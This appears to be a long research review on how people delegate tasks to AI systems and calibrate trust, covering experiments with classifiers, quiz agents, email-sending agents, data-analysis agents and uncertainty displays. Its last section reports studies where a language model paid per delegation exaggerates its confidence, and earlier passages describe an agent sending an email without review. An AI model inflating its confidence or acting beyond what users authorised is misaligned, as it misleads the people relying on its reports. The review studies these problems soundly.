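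Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that demonstrated trust is closer to what trust means in practice, and that stated trust is fragile. But a participant could have trusted the AI and still relied on her own judgment for every mushroom because she overrated her own ability, as Ben did with his invoices.

The size of the penalty did not significantly affect how much people delegated. The payoff rule for delegation predicts this if delegating and answering oneself take the same effort, because the penalty for a wrong answer was the same whether the person or the AI gave it.

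### Deciding before seeing the advice

To calculate a switch rate, researchers must ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. Answering first may change how people respond to the AI's advice. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it made people think for themselves.

Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. About half of their participants decided first, while the rest saw the prediction immediately. Deciding first made the odds of accepting a wrong prediction about 1.6 times as high. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's input. However, only four predictions were wrong, and everyone saw the same four, so the result may partly depend on the particular students in those cases.

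The third dataset that Guo and colleagues reanalysed had more mixed results. In that experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first came closer to relying on the AI the ideal amount, but were slightly worse at telling when its advice was better than their own judgement.

The order also changed the effect of explanations in the student experiment. Average stated trust was higher with explanations than without among people who decided first (3.34 versus 3.20 out of 5), but lower among those who saw the prediction immediately (3.09 versus 3.25). Spillner and colleagues therefore advise developers to test an aid in the order in which people will use it. If the hospital's doctors will see the system's diagnosis as soon as they open a file, developers could draw the wrong conclusion about whether explanations help from a study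 that makes doctors write down their own diagnosis first.

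## How well people delegate, from quiz questions to AI agents

People who can delegate any task to an AI system can match its accuracy by delegating every task. In a 2018 experiment, people with this option were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, attribute this to people's poor knowledge of their own ability. Later studies cover expert quiz players, who delegated better, and AI agents that send emails or analyse data, where good delegation is harder to define.

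### Delegating images to a classifier

In the 2018 experiment, 449 online workers each sorted 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten categories for each photograph. They earned 5 cents for every correct answer. The AI, a 2016 image classifier called Inception v3, got 77 of the 100 right. One group worked alone, while another could delegate any image to the AI, knowing its overall accuracy but not its answer.

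For the third group, Fügener and colleagues reversed the roles. The AI classified an image itself if its confidence in its best answer was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise delegated the image to its human partner. The partners classified all 100 images, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers would have counted.

| Who decides | Images right |
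|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that can delegate to people | 87.0% |
| People who delegate exactly the images they would get wrong | 89.9% |

The last row is a theoretical limit. The AI was right on nearly two-thirds of the images that people got wrong, so people could have gained a lot by delegating those. They gained 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The AI gained ten points by delegating, and only three of its 146 human partners made it do worse than it did alone.

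The AI could delegate well because its confidence was accurate. It was 76.9% confident on average and right 77% of the time. People were much worse at recognising which images were hard for them. On the 59 easier images, they delegated more often as the images got harder. On the other 41, they delegated about 18% of the time regardless of difficulty.

A second experiment, with 453 participants, tested whether people lacked a good strategy for delegating. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate every image they rated below 4, and automatically delegated those images for another group. Both groups delegated about 34% of the images, compared with 13% in a group without advice. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation, about what the AI achieved alone. Fügener and colleagues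 conclude that people were willing to delegate but chose the wrong images.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. People did know something about their own ability. Among the images they kept, participants in the group without advice were right on 43% of those where they rated themselves least certain and 87% of those where they rated themselves most certain. A third experiment, from 2021, also makes it less certain that people are willing to delegate. Half the participants saw their own answer, the AI's and the correct one after each image. The average participant was right only about 54% of the time, yet the median participant delegated one image in 100, with or without this feedback. Participants could have earned more, with less effort, by delegating everything.

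### Quiz teams and their AI teammates

People appear to have delegated better in the quiz tournament where teams could mute their AI teammates. In June 2025, 23 experienced players in nine teams played 24 matches with 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. Individual agents got 30% to 80% of the study's questions right.

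The players knew the agents only by nicknames, such as "Magicarp", and learned about them by watching them play. Each team chose two agents before a round or match. In the in-person tournament, the agents that teams preferred also tended to score more points (correlation 0.76). The correlation in the online tournament was 0.57, which could be due to chance because each tournament had only eight agents.

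Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions, which are the responses to questions that an AI could answer without approval. Teams muted an AI about 150 times. The AI's recent accuracy best predicted muting. Teams also muted the AI up to 30% more on topics hard for it, such as music and spatial reasoning, and tended to let it answer on literature and military history.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active throughout. On average, these eight gained 79% of the points that someone who knew every question and answer in advance could have gained. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AI teammates too much.

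The mutes were less well timed. Only 9% came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early ones were further off, coming 9.8 questions too soon on average, and they were harmful because a muted AI stayed muted for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, but this doesn't fit their other figures, which put the average at most about 1.8 questions too early even if the late mutes were only slightly late.

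The teams were bound to mute the AI somewhat late, since they had no reason to mute it until they had seen it make mistakes. Muting may also have gone better than delegating images because the players had to judge the AI's record, which they could observe, whereas the online workers had to judge their own chances of getting each image right.

The 1,440 adoption decisions came from the other questions, on which teams gave their own answer before seeing those of their two AI teammates.

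| Answer | Right |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AI answers, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams therefore did better than they or their AI teammates could have done alone. In the conference version of their paper, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their chances to use a correct AI answer to fix a wrong one. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.5% of the cases where an AI could have misled them. A longer version gives 3.9% and 1.7%. These rates are approximate, because the opportunities in the longer version add up to 1,664, more than the number of decisions.

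Both rates look low partly because many of the decisions were easy. In about half the cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in the one it had, and it then adopted an AI answer 96% of the time. When a team was wrong and at least one AI had the correct answer, the team kept its own answer 17% of the time if it was confident, but only 1% of the time if it was unsure.

Teams also tended to keep an answer when at least one AI agreed with it. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team kept its wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The AIs split this way in only 31 cases, but those cases account for about half of all missed opportunities. Teams gave up a correct answer 12.9% of the time when neither AI agreed with it, and 0.5% when at least one did.

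Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias. But agreement from a second party is usually a good reason to keep an answer. These 31 cases are the ones in which the majority was wrong, so even a team that used agreement sensibly would have done badly on them.

One researcher watched the match videos and noted why teams changed their answers. When the two AIs disagreed, teams mostly relied on their own knowledge, and when they did, their final answer was right 91% of the time. In about 11 cases they chose by the AIs' confidence scores, and they were right in six. Unlike the image classifier, these agents came from different developers and did not report confidence on a common scale, so a 90% score from one could indicate a lower chance of being right than an 80% score from another.

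Teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, but these features were weak predictors of whether the answer was correct. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better predictors. Citing specific clues as evidence predicted both correctness and the teams' choices. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding such evidence to an explanation would improve decisions.

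### What changes when the system acts

A quiz answer is right or wrong, and a mistake loses a few points. An AI agent may work on a task for hours, edit files, spend money or write to other people. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents interpret vague instructions, so users also give them considerable authority over how to do the task.

This makes P_auto, the system's probability of success, harder to define. A report can be complete but misleading, or accurate but useless to the person who asked for it. An agent can also achieve the goal in a way the user would not have allowed. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a hotel, and it finds an excellent one but pays with her employer's card. The booking succeeds, but the agent has broken what Jacovi and colleagues would call its contract.

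Errors may also be impossible to undo, which affects how a user should delegate even if her trust stays the same. Suppose an agent writes a good email with probability P. Reviewing its draft costs the user r minutes and catches every mistake, and rewriting a bad draft costs her m minutes. A bad email that goes out does damage equivalent to L minutes of her time. Her expected costs are

with review: r + (1 − P) × m

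without review: (1 − P) × L

Skipping the review is cheaper if

1 − P < r / (L − m)

If a user takes 2 minutes to review an AI agent's email and 10 to rewrite a bad one, and would lose 60 by sending a bad one, she should skip the review only if the agent is right more than 96% of the time. If she would lose 300 minutes, the threshold rises to 99.3%. A user who believes the agent is right 98% of the time should therefore let it send minor emails by itself but review important ones. These two choices would look the same in a study that recorded only whether she used the agent.

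The framework in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) treats delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what, with what authority, and who is responsible and accountable for the result. Besides choosing whether to delegate, the person or AI agent handing over a task has to decide how much freedom to give the agent that receives it, whether to check only the result or also the steps, and what that agent may access.

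An agent's permissions should depend on the task. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, an agent could have standing permission to act. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that passes part of the work to another agent should pass on only the permissions that part requires.

Tomašev and colleagues also want the delegating party to keep dividing a task until it can check the result of each part. Code with automatic tests is easy to check, while open-ended research requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. They acknowledge that for short, unimportant tasks, all this may take more resources than the work is worth.

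Their definition of trust includes authority as well as ability. Trust is the degree of belief that the other party can do the task in line with "explicit constraints and implicit intent". Elsewhere they describe trust as a threshold the other party must reach, rather than a belief. They separate both senses of trust from reputation, an agent's public record. An agent could improve its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, so a good record doesn't show that it will do well on a hard one. The framework is a proposal and doesn't show how well people make these decisions.

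### Sending an email without asking

In *Assistant or Actor?* (July 2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared in late 2025 and can run commands, edit files and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. The documents in the tasks were invented, and the email went to a test account.

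After each task, the students rated several statements from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
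| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this when asked what was confusing or risky. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, the regret that an agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if it did the work well. A milder case occurred with the schedule, when eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

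The task was to write and send an email, so what the students had authorised is less clear than the definition suggests. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The agent had followed the explicit instruction but violated an expectation the student had not stated. Whether it was trustworthy depends on whether the instruction or the expectation counts as the contract.

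Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students calibrated their trust to each task. But average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 on four of the five tasks, so the students mainly distinguished the email task from the other four. The study also did not establish how reliable the agent was at each task, so we can't tell whether the students' trust matched its reliability.

The researchers think that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, rather than because the stakes were high. The submission check had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could still check it before submitting. The email also had the lowest rating for success, which could explain some of the lower trust. It always came second, too, and Biswas and colleagues found that expectations can carry over from one task to the next. These differences do not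 explain the demand for approval as easily, since it was about two points higher than for any other task.

The students had to use the agent, so the study measured their stated trust and preferences, not whether they would have chosen to delegate.

### Handing over a data analysis

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) gave people more freedom to decide how much of the work to do themselves. The researchers watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company work on the same problem for 30 minutes. All of them used the agent mode of GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer among the strongest models when the study appeared.

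The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions mentioned, so participants had to create a substitute label. The agent tended to create one that made the model worthless. Suppose it labels everyone who attends few meetings as likely to leave, then trains a model to predict this label from the number of meetings. The model can predict the label correctly more than 90% of the time just by reproducing the rule that created it, without revealing anything about who leaves.

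Of the 15 participants who ended up with a trained model, 11 had one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. They could see all of the agent's work, as the quiz teams could see the AI's answers, but the quiz teams often knew enough to recognise a right answer. A finished analysis with a high accuracy figure gave these participants little reason to look for a mistake.

Two researchers rated how much each participant had left to the agent. Those who stayed more involved completed less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but understood the result better (0.73). The seven participants with the best understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, and the 11 others whose understanding could be scored completed 76%. One designer pasted in the instructions, sent only one other message, and completed everything but could not explain how the model worked. The 30-minute limit probably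 strengthened this trade-off, because anyone who stopped to examine the data had less time to finish.

Ma and colleagues also say that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants with better understanding scored 62% for the validity of their work, compared with 51% for the rest, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance. Experts in data science scored 51% on average for understanding and novices 22%, though three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the whole task to several agents and ran out of time to review the result.

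Participants who reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were not clearly better. Their descriptions of how they delegate also poorly matched what they did. On a five-point scale of human involvement, the 12 novices had rated themselves about one point higher than the researchers did after watching them, while the experts' ratings roughly matched the researchers' on average. The comparison is slightly unfair because participants had described their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar to many of them.

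Comparing the user with the system, as Okamura and Yamada do, leaves out the user's other options in such cases. By that comparison, a designer who cannot build a model at all should delegate to any agent that sometimes succeeds, though she could also deliver no model or ask a data scientist. Suppose a sound model is worth 10 points to the company, a misleading one is worth −10, and having no model is worth 0. If models were sound four times in 15, the rate at which they avoided this flaw in the study, delivering one would lose the company 4.7 points on average. The designer would then be wrong to rely on the agent, even though it would be better at the task than she is.

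### What people say they want to delegate

Surveys can cover many more tasks than experiments, but they record preferences, not choices. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (November 2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues report a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before. Between April and July 2026, each participant read descriptions of nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want a hypothetical AI system to do if it could do all of it.

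| Area | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Most answers therefore fell between the extremes. People who trusted the AI more for a task also wanted it to do more. Each additional point on the five-point trust scale went with about half a point more on the five-point automation scale. People also wanted more automation if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

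The survey's link between trust and delegation agrees with earlier research, which, according to *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), found that trust was the factor most strongly correlated with people's preferences about which tasks to delegate. But each person in the survey rated both trust and delegation in one sitting, for a system that did not exist. The ratings can't show whether anyone's trust was appropriate, and they may exaggerate how closely trust and delegation are linked in practice.

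Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. Many wanted it to do much of the work while they kept control of the important decisions. One person, for example, wanted it to find an appointment time but ask before confirming. The researchers call this *bounded autonomy*. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to review or approve what the AI did, or to keep the final say.

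That is far below the near-unanimous demand for approval among the students whose agent had just sent an email. The two groups answered different questions, and the survey question did not mention approval, but people may also not think to ask for a confirmation step until an agent has acted without one. The survey can't show whether this is true, because none of its respondents had to deal with the results of an agent's actions. *Delegating or Doing?* comes closer, with an interface in which people can either carry out each operation themselves or hand it to an agent, so researchers can see when they actually delegate.

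## Interventions that change delegation

A clerk who can hand invoices to an AI system will do so if she thinks it is better at checking them than she is. A designer can improve her choices by correcting her estimate of the system's ability, as the explanations in the calorie study were meant to do, or her estimate of her own. A designer can also intervene as she chooses, for example by having her give her own answer before she sees the system's advice, or by warning her when she seems to be choosing badly.

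### A warning after a poor choice

Okamura and Yamada tested such warnings on people who flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. Ten of the 30 checkpoints had potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph of the road themselves. They had eight and a half minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers told participants that people got 75% of manual inspections right on average, and that the automatic inspection was very reliable but depended on the weather.

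For the first six checkpoints, the weather was good and the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the picture went dark, and the inspection's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. An indicator in the corner of the screen showed the inspection's reliability throughout.

A program checked each choice as follows:

1. If the participant chooses the automatic inspection while P_man > P_auto, count the choice as over-trust.
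2. If she also over-trusted the drone at either of the previous two checkpoints, show her a cue.

A cue therefore appeared only after a second poor choice within three checkpoints. It came just after the participant pressed the button, too late to change that inspection but in time to affect the next one. Depending on their group, participants saw a red warning triangle, heard a falling tone, read the message "This choice might not be a good idea", or saw a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes. A fifth group received no cues.

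The table compares the first six checkpoints with the 10th to the 15th, when the storm was under way and participants could have seen cues.

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Predicted accuracy, storm | Actual accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 58% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 63% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% | 65% |
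| Message | 17% | 63% | 73% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 63% | 62% |

Without cues, people did not inspect significantly more of the road by hand during the storm, although the indicator showed that the drone had become much less reliable. All four cues increased manual inspections, but only the message group inspected significantly more by hand in the storm than the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the word "choice" helped because it pointed people to what they could do about the problem.

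The predicted accuracies follow from the manual rates. Participants got about 86% of their manual inspections right during the storm, so a group that inspects a share m of the checkpoints by hand should be right on

m × 0.86 + (1 − m) × 0.50

of them. This gives 0.58 for the group without cues and 0.73 for the message group, close to the 0.60 and 0.72 they achieved. The groups' accuracies did not differ significantly, but the gap is about what the change in choices should produce. Six inspections per person were probably too few to establish it. The message group still fell well short of 86%, which it might have reached by inspecting everything by hand. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because it comes only from the inspections people chose to do themselves.

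Accuracy is also a crude measure here. Someone who reported "no pothole" at all 30 checkpoints would have been right at 20 of them, or 67%, without finding any damage. Sensitivity, which in this experiment measures how well the inspections distinguished damaged road from sound road, avoids this problem. It was significantly higher in the message group (0.92) than in the group without cues (0.38).

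The time limit explains only a little of participants' 78% rate of reliance on the drone in the storm. The researchers expected each checkpoint to take 10 seconds to reach, and then 10 seconds to inspect automatically or 15 by hand. At that pace, participants had time for 14 manual inspections out of 22. Someone who had used the drone for the first six checkpoints could therefore have inspected all but two of the rest by hand.

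A bigger concern is that the researchers excluded 78 of the 194 participants, who flew the drone off the route and did not reach the 15th checkpoint in time. This left 116 people. If the groups started at equal sizes, each had about 39 members, of whom 29 remained in the message group and only 18 in the red triangle group. A preference for manual work would not by itself have excluded anyone, since 15 manual inspections should take just over six minutes. But the exclusions may have left the groups less similar than random assignment had made them, and the results apply only to people who could steer the drone.

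It is also unclear whether the message lowered participants' estimate of the drone's trustworthiness or whether they simply obeyed a warning. The researchers did not measure P_trust, and every cue appeared when manual inspection was the better choice, so a message that made people warier of the drone in all weather would have produced the same results. Returning to sunny weather, or showing another group the same message at random times, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

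### What the program has to know

The program could identify a poor choice only because the researchers had set P_auto themselves and correctly assumed how it compared with people's average P_man. Outside a simulation, a designer would have to estimate both.

Okamura and Yamada suggest using practice trials to estimate P_man, the person's own accuracy, but the estimate is rough. Someone who is right 75% of the time will score below 65% or above 85% on 20 trials about one time in five. The estimate is precise enough for comparison with a system whose accuracy has dropped to 50%, but not with one that is 80% accurate. A program that misjudged whether the person or the system was more accurate would warn people against their good choices.

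If a designer knows that the automatic inspection has become useless, switching it off might be simpler than warning the user. A warning makes more sense when the estimate is uncertain or when the user may have a good reason to rely on the system anyway, such as being busy with something more important.

Later systems estimate more of these quantities while people work. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Fukuchi and Yamada that predicts whether a person will rely on a machine if shown a confidence score, and if not. It shows the score to encourage reliance only if the score would make reliance more likely and the machine will probably succeed. This gave people fewer cues to read while still avoiding over-reliance and under-reliance. *CRiDiT* (2026) displays a score for the machine's trustworthiness, an estimate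 of the user's trust, and the gap between them, with a warning where appropriate. Only 15 people tried it, five in each of three scenarios, which is too few to tell whether such warnings improve decisions. A researcher also secretly intervened in the sessions.

### Machines that ask for help

Warmsley and colleagues also built a system that estimates its own chance of success on each task. Participants worked with image classifiers that were right 80% of the time. Before seeing the classifier's label, they saw the image and a message that the classifier did or did not need assistance. They could ignore the message, and had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves.

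Each participant worked with two classifiers of equal accuracy, on 50 images each. One classifier's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen label, a common measure that is often high even when the label is wrong. The other's confidence came from a separate neural network, which the researchers trained to output 1 when the label was correct and 0 when it was not. Both classifiers displayed a request for help when their confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by five points when a participant ignored a request and rose by five when a participant stepped in without a request.

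| Average per participant | Label probability | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors left uncorrected | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Correct labels needlessly taken over | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Final labels right | 90% | 95% |

The learned self-assessment improved people's choices. The game awarded 100 points for leaving a correct label alone or replacing a wrong one, and nothing otherwise. Participants averaged about 72 points per image with the first classifier and 87 with the second. Someone who never intervened would have averaged 80, so participants with the first classifier would have scored more by accepting every label, although they would have got fewer images right.

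Stated trust also rose, by about 34% in this round of the experiment and 52% in a second round with a different rule for requesting help. The extra trust may have been justified even though the two classifiers were equally accurate, because a classifier that requests help at the right time is more useful to work with. The ratings can't show whether trust rose by the right amount.

Each round had only eight participants, all engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers worked. The images were also easy for people. If participants were right whenever they took over, the uncorrected errors would give final accuracies of 90.5% and 95.3%, which match the reported figures. Participants therefore had little need to judge their own ability, which is often the harder part of delegating.

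### Correcting self-confidence

Telling a clerk how accurate an AI system is can worsen her decisions about delegating if she also misjudges her own accuracy. Suppose she is right on 75% of invoices but believes she is right on 95%, and believes the system is right on 98% when it is right on 90%. She correctly delegates, because she overestimates both but still ranks the system higher. Once she learns the system's true accuracy, she stops delegating and checks the invoices herself, and accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. She would have kept delegating if she had been told her own accuracy, either alone or along with the system's.

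Knowing her average accuracy may not be enough either. Suppose she gets 95% of typed invoices right but only 55% of handwritten ones, with equal numbers of each, while the system gets 80% of both right. If she knows only that she averages 75%, she'll delegate everything and 80% will be right. If she delegates only the handwritten invoices, 87.5% will be right. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that some researchers therefore recommend considering how likely both the AI and the person are to be right on each case, instead of the AI's confidence alone.

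Giving people this kind of self-knowledge is hard. In the image experiments by Fügener and colleagues, advising people to delegate images they were uncertain about barely improved accuracy, and feedback after each image did not lead them to delegate more.

Access to an AI system may even make self-confidence less accurate. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When the advice was available, people almost stopped declining and were right about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. The results were similar whether they had asked for the advice or simply seen it on the screen.

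Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people ask for the AI's advice less often, follow it less, answer more accurately and decline to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without the AI. This intervention changed choices as well as opinions. But because the advice was always wrong, anything that made people use it less would have improved their results. It would take an experiment with both good and bad advice to find out whether rewards help people tell them apart.

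### Telling users what the system gets wrong

Knowing how reliable a system is can affect both trust and reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which people who knew the reliability of an aid for identifying targets in combat trusted it more and relied on it more than people who did not. It is less clear that warning users about a system's particular weaknesses works.

Ventura and colleagues tested it in an experiment whose hypotheses they had preregistered. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 images of skin lesions each. Each image came with an AI model's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. The reliability score reflected how closely the image resembled the model's training images.

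Participants received one of five introductions. One contained no example predictions. Three contained two examples, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction. For each lesion, participants then rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy, all from 0 to 100.

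The warning about altered photographs had a detectable effect on these ratings, mainly compared with the introduction without examples. It had no clear effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers accounted for differences such as people's prior tendency to trust AI. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident hardly mattered. The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between people's ratings for individual cases and the model's measured performance.

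By contrast, the set of 15 images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust ratings were from the model's accuracy. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how well the model did on those images. But some of the 31% probably arises simply because the model's accuracy differed between sets. If everyone rated every prediction 70, they would be three points off in a set where the model was right on 11 of 15 images (73%), and 17 points off in a set where it was right on eight (53%). The set of images would then explain all the variation, even though nobody had noticed how well the model did. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

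Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 images, which is not surprising because they never learned which predictions were correct. They also never had to choose between the model and their own judgement, so the experiment shows an effect on stated trust but did not measure delegation.

### Showing uncertainty with each answer

Users can't learn from a general warning which answers to doubt, so many designers show the system's uncertainty about each answer in words, numbers or colours.

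In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often.

Less agreement with an AI system is an improvement only if most of the answers people reject are wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it hedges every answer and a user rejects 20 at random, she rejects about 14 right answers and six wrong ones. If it hedges only 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, and she rejects all 20, she rejects five right answers and 15 wrong ones.

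*PaperTrail* (2026) reviews research in which marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably make reliance more appropriate. In the same research, links to sources that people can check did better, reducing reliance on wrong answers while supporting it on right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) concludes from earlier research that results depend heavily on what a system shows and how, and that attempts to calibrate trust do not always succeed. Benk and Sokol cite a 2026 paper by Victor Ojewale and colleagues on visual uncertainty cues whose title, *More is not better*, suggests the same difficulty.

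Other evidence concerns what people believe about a model's accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) calls the difference between a model's confidence and people's confidence in its answers the *calibration gap*. The researchers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models (UC Irvine, 2025). Wording that conveyed uncertainty changed people's estimates, but longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

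*Shades of Uncertainty* (2026) tested displays of uncertainty for medical predictions. A continuous scale helped users recognise the model's limits, while a two-level display temporarily raised their confidence. Users who can't check an answer also find it hard to notice when such a display is wrong.

### When the system gains from exaggerating

Confidence displays and requests for help are useful only if the agent is honest about its confidence. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, the agent earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user can do each task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the fee and risk failure. She doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and the agent must weigh the fee for this task against its reputation for the next.

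If the agent's reputation can survive a failure, its best strategy is to report high confidence on every task. If a failure would cost it the next fee, an agent that cares enough about the future exaggerates its confidence on only some of the hard tasks. The more the user trusts the agent, the more often it exaggerates, because she is more likely to blame a failure on bad luck.

The researchers also gave a language model real multiple-choice mathematics questions. When they simply asked how confident it was, its confidence averaged 82%, and it got 73% of the questions right. When it stood to earn fees, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right.

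| | Asked directly | Paid for delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in right answers minus wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when it reported at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

A user who needs a system to be right at least 80% of the time could safely act on those reports of 90% or more in the first case but not in the second.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose from the model's exaggeration, based on how it behaved when they had told it its true chance of success. A user who believed its reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Most of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated, because she would still learn too little from its reports about which tasks were hard.

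One remedy is to penalise inaccurate reports, for example with

penalty = (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent with a 60% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.24 if it reports 60%, and 0.33 if it reports 90%. Honesty is therefore its best strategy if the penalty is all that matters. But suppose the user delegates only when the agent reports 90%. Even if someone checks every answer the agent would have given, exaggerating costs it only 0.09 more, so it still gains by exaggerating if its fee is worth more than that. Arghal and colleagues note that earlier research found similar failures when forecasters had a stake in the decision.

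A designer could raise the penalty, or take the confidence estimate from a component whose training does not reward delegation. Warmsley and colleagues, for example, trained a separate network only to predict whether the classifier's label was correct. Its predictions could still be wrong, especially for unfamiliar images, but its training did not reward exaggerated confidence.
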